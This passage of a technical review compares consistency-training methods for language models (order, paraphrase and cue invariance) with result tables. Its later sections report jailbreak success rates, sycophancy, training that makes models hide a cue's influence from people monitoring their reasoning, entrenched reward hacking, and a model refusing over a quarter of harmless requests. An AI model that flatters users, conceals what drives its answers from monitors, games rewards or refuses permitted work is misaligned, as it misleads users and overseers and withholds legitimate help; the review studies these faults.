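DGAO at α = 0.5 differs from GRPO. If every answer to a question is correct, GRPO gives them zero advantage, while DGAO gives them a positive advantage as long as the batch contains some wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, DGAO discourages them all. Both effects come from using the batch mean as the baseline, an existing technique. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Apart from how it handles the drift penalty, this is DGAO at α = 0.5 applied to shuffled prompts. Its other variant subtracts the group mean before normalising over the batch,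 which matches DGAO at α = 0.

Hu and colleagues also found that normalising within each group can encourage overfitting. A model trained with GRPO on only 30 competition problems solved 95.0 per cent of them on a first attempt, but none of the following year's problems. With batch normalisation, the model solved 71.0 per cent of the training problems and 2.5 per cent of the following year's. The same effect might explain some of DGAO's advantage over GRPO.

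### What the ablations show

Chu and colleagues tested eleven values of α with Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA, a question-answering task with five documents. The table shows four of them.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.72 | 81.21 |
| α = 0 (no between-group advantage) | 61.98 | 80.30 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.51 | 84.72 |
| α = 0.8 | 59.80 | 87.50 |
| α = 1 (no within-group advantage) | 57.82 | 80.39 |

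Removing the between-group advantage lowers consistency by 4.42 points. In the formula, raising α from 0 to 0.5 only changes the baseline from the group mean to the batch mean, so the result shows that the choice of baseline matters. Chu and colleagues take it as evidence that the between-group advantage rewards stability, but it doesn't establish that.

When α is above 0.5, the group term has a positive weight, and every answer gets more credit if the model usually answers that question correctly. Consistency rises up to α = 0.8 while accuracy falls, as one might expect if training starts to encourage wrong answers. But at α = 1, where the supposed stability reward is strongest, consistency drops below its level after ordinary fine-tuning.

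One likely reason is noise in the credit each answer receives. At α = 1, with eight orders, an answer affects its own credit mainly through its one-eighth share of R_group. The rest of R_group comes from seven answers the model generated separately, and their scores don't indicate whether this answer was good.

### DGAO on three models and five datasets

The table shows the change in accuracy, followed by the change in consistency rate, for each method compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Both are in points. SST-2 prompts contain 16 labelled film reviews, and GSM8K and CM17K prompts contain four solved mathematics problems.

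| Dataset | Method | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Augmentation | −1.03 / +1.95 | −1.85 / 0.00 | −1.34 / +0.71 |
| | DGAO | +0.05 / +2.02 | +1.17 / +0.06 | +0.13 / +0.08 |
| SQuAD v2 | Augmentation | −3.38 / +0.65 | −15.62 / −6.36 | −10.17 / −0.73 |
| | DGAO | +0.66 / +0.44 | +1.71 / +0.62 | +1.73 / +0.18 |
| SearchQA | Augmentation | +1.13 / +5.37 | −2.38 / +5.24 | −1.08 / +5.73 |
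| | DGAO | +3.38 / +2.27 | +3.79 / +3.51 | +3.38 / +2.51 |
| GSM8K | Augmentation | −8.72 / +0.47 | −8.49 / +1.22 | −3.06 / +3.88 |
| | DGAO | +0.38 / +0.61 | +0.34 / +1.69 | +0.36 / +0.04 |
| CM17K | Augmentation | −9.50 / +5.18 | −5.08 / +6.67 | −1.85 / +10.86 |
| | DGAO | +1.02 / −0.78 | +0.11 / +0.16 | +0.39 / +0.25 |

DGAO raised accuracy in all 15 cases and consistency in 14. For Qwen on CM17K, consistency fell from 78.02 to 77.24 per cent. Nine of the 14 consistency gains are below one point, and the results have no error margins. The gains are clearest on SearchQA, where Llama's accuracy rose by 3.79 points, almost exactly the gain from placing the relevant document first by hand. Both measures also rose on every dataset for Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.2-11B. Telling Llama-3.2-3B in the prompt to ignore the order changed each measure by less than 0.4 points.

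It is unclear how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. DGAO begins with ordinary fine-tuning on half of the 16,000 shuffled prompts and then uses the other half for reinforcement learning, but Chu and colleagues give no scores for the model between the two stages. They also report that GRPO reached 73.11 per cent accuracy on SQuAD v2, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, although DGAO at α = 0, which uses a similar formula, reached 75.41 per cent. Training Qwen-2.5-3B on SearchQA took about four times as long with DGAO as with ordinary fine-tuning.

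The overconfidence rates for the mathematics datasets may be unreliable. A question's most frequent answer is either correct or wrong, so the consistency rate can't exceed the sum of accuracy and the overconfidence rate. Five of the 45 published results exceed this limit, and four of those are for DGAO on mathematics. On CM17K, for example, Llama with DGAO has an accuracy of 15.19 and an overconfidence rate of 51.14. These add up to 66.33, but the reported consistency rate is 70.61. The reported fall in overconfidence from 56.80 to 51.14 may therefore be partly a counting error.

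### Longer prompts and other tasks

Chu and colleagues also tested the SQuAD v2 models on many more documents than the five used in training. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy, followed by its consistency rate.

| Training | 5 documents | 32 documents | 64 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.73 / 88.98 | 60.61 / 77.24 | 49.25 / 67.50 |
| Augmentation | 58.11 / 82.62 | 37.48 / 61.89 | 24.99 / 50.14 |
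| DGAO | 75.44 / 89.60 | 63.89 / 78.57 | 52.75 / 68.33 |

DGAO kept its lead over ordinary fine-tuning on longer prompts, and its lead in accuracy grew slightly. However, its consistency rate still fell by 21 points as the number of documents rose from 5 to 64. On SST-2 with 32 examples, DGAO improved consistency by only 0.07 points, and accuracy was 57.91 per cent on a task with two possible labels.

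To test whether stability carries over to other tasks, Chu and colleagues trained on SQuAD v2 or CM17K and tested on the other three datasets. They report the consistency rate divided by accuracy, and this ratio was higher for these models than for models fine-tuned on the test task. But losing accuracy also raises the ratio. On GSM8K, augmentation increased Llama's ratio from 2.5 to 4.0, which would count as a large improvement by this measure even though it was the failure that led to DGAO.

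### How PA-GRPO compares orders

PA-GRPO is for tasks where a model chooses between listed options, either answering multiple-choice questions or judging which of two responses is better. In these tasks, ordinary GRPO can give no training signal against order sensitivity. Suppose a model always picks the better response when it comes first and never when it comes second. Within each order, all the answers have the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

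Zheng and colleagues solve this by putting the answers from all orders of a question into one group. Each answer's advantage, which they call the cross-permutation advantage, is measured against the mean reward of that group, as in DGAO's within-group advantage. In the example, half of the answers in the group are correct, so those get a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative advantage. For questions with four options, PA-GRPO uses the four rotations and the reversed list, with eight answers to each, or 40 in all. For pairs, it uses both orders and 16 answers.

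The second change is a consistency-aware reward:

reward = accuracy (±1) + λ · agreement (±1)

For a multiple-choice question, an answer gets +1 for agreement if it matches the most frequent of the 40 answers, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie. For a pair of responses, PA-GRPO matches each answer in one order with an answer in the other, and both get +1 if they choose the same response. Agreement depends on the option's content, not its letter. The default λ is 1. This description omits small rewards for length and format.

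### PA-GRPO's results

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B only on examples where Llama's answer had changed with the order. They tested the models on four sets of pairs and three sets of multiple-choice questions, in every order. For pairs, consistency is the share with the same choice in both orders. For multiple choice, it is the average share of the 24 orders that give the most frequent answer. The table shows Llama's averages over the seven benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

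| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| GRPO | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| GRPO with consistency reward | 65.9 | 76.0 |
| GRPO with cross-permutation advantage | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| PA-GRPO | 68.7 | 78.3 |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 67.3 | 74.9 |

In the main results, PA-GRPO reasons before answering and is 34.7 points more consistent than the untrained model, which answers directly. Reasoning alone gives the untrained model two thirds of that gain. When both reason first, PA-GRPO improves consistency by 11.6 points, compared with 8.2 for ordinary GRPO on shuffled prompts. When both answer directly, PA-GRPO improves it by 31.3 points, so the training has a larger effect when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

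Adding either of the two new parts to GRPO raises consistency by a little over one point, and adding both raises it by 3.4. The consistency reward alone slightly lowers accuracy. PA-GRPO leads GRPO by 5.8 points on Qwen3-8B (84.8 against 79.0) but by only 0.8 on Qwen3-32B (88.0 against 87.2).

Llama's largest accuracy gain over GRPO, from 48.2 to 57.1 per cent on JudgeBench, doesn't fit the other figures. Llama chose correctly in both orders for 32.4 per cent of the pairs and changed its choice with the order for 41.7 per cent. When its choice changed, at most one of the two choices was correct, so its accuracy could be at most 53.3 per cent.

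The stability also depends on how the options move. In training, the option texts swapped places while the letters A and B stayed in order. After PA-GRPO, Llama's consistency on PreferenceBench was 87.2 per cent for this kind of swap, but 66.9 per cent when each letter moved with its text and 62.8 per cent when only the letters swapped.

### Correct in every order, or merely in agreement

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning against order sensitivity before DGAO, which Chu and colleagues describe as the first to do so. *J1* trained models to judge which of two responses is better, and one version rewarded a judgement only if it was correct in both orders. The paper compares this with a version that trained on both orders but rewarded each judgement separately.

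| Training of the 8-billion-parameter J1 | Accuracy, one order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, joint reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Adding the second order made almost no difference on the PPE Correctness benchmark until the reward depended on both orders. The joint reward raised worst-case accuracy by 4.8 points but lowered accuracy in one order by 0.8 points. A model that scored each response in a separate prompt did better still, ranking 53.8 per cent of the pairs correctly and giving equal scores to 9.4 per cent.

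J1's joint reward and PA-GRPO's agreement term look quite different. The table shows the rewards for the two answers in a pair, with λ = 1.

| Outcome | Accuracy only | J1 | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in both orders | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Correct in one order | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under PA-GRPO, two wrong answers receive a higher total reward (0) than one correct and one wrong answer (−2), but training credits each answer only with its own reward. The training signal therefore depends on how much more reward a correct answer receives than a wrong one in the same order. If the model is correct in the other order with probability p, this margin is p for J1 and 2 + 2λ(2p − 1) for PA-GRPO, which equals 4p when λ = 1. At that setting, PA-GRPO's penalty for disagreement gives the same average push as J1's reward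 for being correct in both orders, apart from scale.

Both rewards favour the weaker order. If the model is correct with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the margin in the weaker order is twice as large. But both give little guidance on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. A joint reward also becomes rare as the number of orders grows. A model that is correct 80 per cent of the time in each of eight orders would earn it on about 17 per cent of attempts.

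A larger λ can do harm. With λ = 2, PA-GRPO's margin becomes negative when p is below one quarter, and training then pushes the model towards the wrong answer to increase agreement. In multiple-choice questions, the model can fail to learn which option is right even with λ = 1. If 24 of the 40 answers choose the same wrong option and 16 are correct, all 40 get a reward of zero. With λ = 2, the wrong answers get +1 and the correct ones −1. When Zheng and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 2, Llama's accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and consistency improved on only three.

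At the extreme, training can reward agreement alone, without using correct answers. A constant output would then earn the maximum reward, just as it would fully satisfy a consistency penalty with no task loss. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding the majority answer can also create a feedback loop, in which training makes a wrong majority answer even more frequent. The majority was wrong much more often on harder questions.

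This doesn't always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that majority-vote rewards often recover most of the gain from training on correct answers, because errors on different questions tend to cancel out. Randomly flipping up to 30 per cent of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same proportion according to a shared rule destroyed it. A preference for the first option is such a rule, so voting within a single order could reinforce it. Voting over all the rotations puts each option first once, which should remove much of that preference but not errors the model makes in every order.

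## Rewording and misleading cues: the same objective beyond order

The consistency penalty compares a model's outputs for two versions of a prompt. The versions can differ in order, in wording, or in whether they contain a cue, which is text that suggests an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". Two paraphrases are usually equally trustworthy, like two shuffles of a list. When one version contains a cue, the developer normally trusts the version without it (the clean prompt) and can use the model's answer to that version as the target. The choice of target determines which behaviour the training preserves.

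### Which version the others copy

A one-way target comes from one trusted version, and training moves the others towards it. A symmetric penalty lets every version move. (CORD chooses its partner order, but its penalty is still symmetric.) In swarm distillation, a symmetric method for reworded prompts, each version acts as a teacher for the others. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, proved that this pulls every version towards the average:

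Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(qᵢ ‖ p) = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + constant

Here qᵢ is the output for version i, held fixed during the update, wᵢ is its weight, q̄ is the weighted average of these outputs, and p is the output being trained. The output for a confident, correct version moves towards q̄ like all the others. Their own method, Flip-Flop Consistency, uses the majority's answer instead of the average.

Suppose a two-option question has three versions. The table shows the probability of the correct answer in each version before training, with the trusted version first, and then the target probability for every version under each method.

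| Before training | One-way target | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 |

The one-way target preserves a good reference when the other versions contradict it, but it also copies a bad reference when both other versions are right. The majority vote does very well or very badly, depending on whether most versions are right. Averaging avoids both extremes but weakens the best version.

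### Majority votes across rewordings

Flip-Flop Consistency trains on questions without their correct answers, each written in 4 to 15 prompt formats:

1. The model scores the answer options in every format, and its top choice in each counts as a vote.
2. If more than half of the formats agree, their answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Otherwise, training skips the question.
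3. One loss term raises the probability of the pseudo-label in every format.
4. A second term picks out the formats that favour the majority answer most confidently. It moves all the other formats, both hesitant and dissenting, towards the average output of this group, using the KL divergence. The pull is stronger when the group is much more confident than the rest.

A Jensen-Shannon term also keeps the confident formats close to one another. If every format already confidently gives the same answer, the second term drops out.

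Hejabi and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B on 11 classification datasets. Agreement between formats rose by 11.62 points on average, and mean F1 rose by 8.94. Swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised F1 by 1.40.

Almost all of the improvement came from the pseudo-labels. The pseudo-label loss alone raised agreement by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36, so pulling the predictions that disagreed towards the confident group added about half a point of F1 and did not increase agreement. Hejabi and colleagues also used labelled validation questions to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the method isn't entirely label-free.

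On three datasets, the untrained model was too weak for its majority answer to be reliable. CB tests whether a text supports a claim, WSC tests what a pronoun refers to, and WiC tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The table shows F1, followed by agreement.

| Dataset | Untrained | Flip-Flop Consistency | Swarm distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 31.70 / 46.73 | 31.81 / 50.26 | 34.32 / 40.78 |
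| WSC | 42.39 / 74.29 | 41.68 / 75.23 | 46.06 / 68.58 |
| WiC | 11.45 / 85.00 | 9.99 / 87.01 | 14.57 / 90.73 |

Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement on all three without a real gain in F1. Swarm distillation had the higher F1 on each, as expected if averaging preserves some of a correct minority's influence. But CB and WSC have only 57 and 104 test questions, so chance could explain those differences.

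### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

In a RAG system, rewording a question can also change which documents the retriever finds. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured both effects with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. A judge model rated 77.8 per cent of pairs of answers to paraphrased questions as consistent. When every paraphrase came with the same documents, the figure was 88.5 per cent, so different documents accounted for about half of the inconsistency.

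The paper's method, Con-RAG, trains only the answering model. For each question, the model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases. An answer's reward is its average word overlap with the answers to the other paraphrases. The target is symmetric because no paraphrase serves as the reference. Comparing every answer with all those from other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so Con-RAG compares each answer with only three of them, for a total of 72.

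The published formula has the same problem that PA-GRPO fixes in ordinary GRPO. It calculates each answer's advantage relative only to other answers to the same paraphrase, so the model learns nothing if it always gives one answer to the first paraphrase and a different one to the second.

When correct answers are available, Con-RAG adds a reward for accuracy. With both rewards, Llama's consistency on TriviaQA rose from 77.8 to 91.3 per cent and its exact-match accuracy from 56 to 77 per cent. An experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B tested the two rewards separately. The "contains the answer" measure counts responses in which the correct answer appears anywhere.

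| Reward | Exact match | Contains the answer | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Consistency | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Accuracy | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

The consistency reward alone raised exact match by 9.5 points but raised the share of responses containing the answer by only 1.0, so it seems to have taught the model mainly to answer in the expected short form. Even this version used labels indirectly, because the model that wrote the paraphrases had access to the correct answers.

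For questions with long answers, Con-RAG used no accuracy reward and relied on a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Consistency rose from 62.8 to 72.7 per cent on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, and from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent on Natural Questions. Judged accuracy rose from 74 to 78 per cent on ELI5 but fell from 61 to 59 per cent on Natural Questions. The paper warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one. This concern also applies to DGAO's example of the same wrong answer in all eight orders.

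### Training on the model's own clean answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treated both as inconsistencies between a clean prompt and an altered one, and compared two one-way methods.

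Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. The original model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the altered prompt:

loss = −log p(y | altered prompt), where y is the original model's answer to the clean prompt

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the internal representations:

loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖ h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

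Here h is a token's representation in the model being trained, and h₀ is its representation in the frozen original model. The loss covers only the tokens after the last difference between the two prompts, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching representations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts with a misleading suggestion and overwrote its representations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. When they overwrote a single layer, the rate reached only 65 per cent.

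The main experiment covered four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each table cell gives the percentages before training, after BCT and after ACT. The first measure is how often the model avoids a wrong answer that the user suggests. The last measure uses requests that look harmful but aren't.

| Model | Wrong suggestion avoided | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
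| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.7 / 64.0 | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 | 95.2 / 92.2 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 80.0 / 82.4 | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 93.3 / 90.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 74.0 / 73.3 | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 | 98.1 / 92.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 79.5 / 80.1 | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 97.1 / 89.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 89.2 / 86.7 | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 98.1 / 73.1 / 95.2 |

The two methods were about equally good against sycophancy. BCT stopped many more jailbreaks, but after BCT Gemini refused over a quarter of the harmless requests, a small set of 105. The training data probably contributed to these refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguise, so every BCT target was a refusal. A model that refuses everything would fit those targets well, much as a constant output satisfies a consistency penalty. They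 expected that adding harmless requests with normal answers to the training data would solve the problem, but did not test this.

A symmetric penalty would be riskier here, because training could also close the gap between the two prompts by making the model less likely to refuse the plain request.

It also matters that the current model generates the targets. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy, using answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as targets, lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. With its own answers as targets, accuracy was 89.1 per cent.

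### Four methods on five models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods that match other internal quantities. AttCT matches the attention weights, and MLPCT matches activations in the layers that process each token separately. The paper compared the methods on five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. "Cue effect" is how much a suggested answer raises the chance that the model gives that answer, relative to the untrained model.

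| Method | Cue effect | Jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | 35% |
| BCT | 0.78 | 36% |
| ACT | 0.04 | – |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 37% |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 27% |

(The paper lists a jailbreak figure for ACT but also states that ACT wasn't tested on jailbreaks, so the table omits it.)

BCT did much worse here than in the earlier study on both measures. The two studies used different training data and different jailbreaks, and Gautam and colleagues trained only small added matrices, so the ranking of the methods seems to depend on the set-up. AttCT's average also hides a failure on Qwen3-4B, where the jailbreak success rate rose from 6 to 27 per cent.

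Learning to resist suggested answers did not eliminate sycophancy in general. On a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, the rate fell only from 90 per cent to between 78 and 84 per cent, where 50 per cent means no sycophancy.

Internal matching also depends on where the alteration is. Some attacks insert words at the start of the model's reply. They leave the prompt unchanged, so its representations already match and the internal methods have almost nothing to correct. BCT trains on the reply instead, and it lowered the success rate of these attacks from 44 per cent to zero.

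Training against one problem can make another worse. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma-3-27B to respond calmly when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Jailbreaks then succeeded 87 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

### Matching a rate instead of a whole response

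BCT's targets are complete responses to prompts without a cue, so they never mention one. Training on them discourages the model from mentioning a cue in its written reasoning, even when the cue still affects its answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this "obfuscation" in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. People who monitor the model's reasoning would then miss the cue's effect.

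Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model does one thing, such as choosing the cued answer. The reward for a response to the altered prompt is

reward = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

where p is the share of responses to that prompt that choose the cued answer, p_ref is the share for the clean prompt, and T is 1 if this response chooses it and 0 if not. If the shares are 0.40 and 0.05, a response that chooses the cued answer gets −0.35 · 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the shares converge, and it doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions.

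The same formula covers both kinds of target. If the clean prompt is the only reference, the other versions' rates move towards its rate. If every version is a reference, all the rates move towards their average. Unlike BCT's fixed answers, p_ref comes from the model in its current state and can drift during training. An optional reward ties p_ref to its original value, but the experiments did not use this reward.

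Imran and colleagues used BCT and RMCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that included an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on harder questions with this cue and five others. BCT had a larger effect than RMCT on the trained cue. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only RMCT helped GPT-OSS.

When a cue changed the answer, both models mentioned it much less often after BCT. RMCT caused no significant drop in mentions of the new cues, though GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less. A version of BCT trained only on clean prompts left the rate of mentions almost unchanged, so the drop after BCT came from the consistency objective and not from fine-tuning in general.

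RMCT needed 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect. But RMCT samples 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in all.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

The studies so far measured success with cues that name wrong answers, but users sometimes suggest the right answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions, and tested the models with both right and wrong suggestions.

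Every method reduced the influence of wrong suggestions on the models, but it reduced the influence of correct ones by about as much. On questions that the models answered wrongly without help, the two reductions differed by at most 7 percentage points. An order-invariant model similarly loses useful information when it ignores a good retriever's ranking.

The result follows from the objective because the loss is lowest when the model ignores the cue completely. The training data also gave little evidence that the cues were reliable, since only about 20 per cent of them were correct, compared with 25 per cent for random guesses on a four-option question. Gupta and colleagues tried BCT targets that depended on whether the cue was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

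The effect also depended on the cue's position. All the training cues came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. RMCT on Llama depended least on position.

On Gemma, part of RMCT's apparent success came from the trained model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54 per cent of questions without a cue. A model that usually answers D will seldom follow a cue towards another letter. Matching the rate of one behaviour does not constrain the rest of the output, which allowed both this shortcut and honest mentions of the cue.

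Gupta and colleagues tested whether training had removed the mechanism behind the errors. They took a few attention heads that carry the cue's influence and reset them to the values they had on the clean prompt. This corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 per cent. Training had weakened the cue's influence, but what remained still passed largely through the same heads.

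### When the clean answer is itself at fault

Training with a one-way target teaches the model to copy whatever it does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues therefore filtered their jailbreak data so that the clean behaviour was safe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that already behaved badly. They fine-tuned seven open models to show one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models, then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared for BCT and ACT.

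| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT's increase was less regular and could be due to chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the prompt and strengthens those that are stable. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models, which in Africa and Mani's tests were often sycophantic even on clean prompts.

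The published example makes this explanation harder to assess. Its clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so it isn't clear what sycophancy the answer could pass on. The problem was also much smaller in models with ordinary safety and instruction training. In Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

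Some of the improvement on other faults may not come from consistency. Africa and Mani also trained models on their own single most likely answers, without comparing answers or selecting among them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Having the model revise its answers before training on them raised sycophancy by 7.8 points.

The training also had side effects on behaviour it did not target. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

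A symmetric penalty would not fix a faulty reference, since it has no effect on a fault that every version of the prompt triggers equally. If only the clean prompt triggers the fault, a one-way target spreads it in full to the altered prompts, while a symmetric penalty weakens it on the clean prompt and spreads a milder form to the rest.
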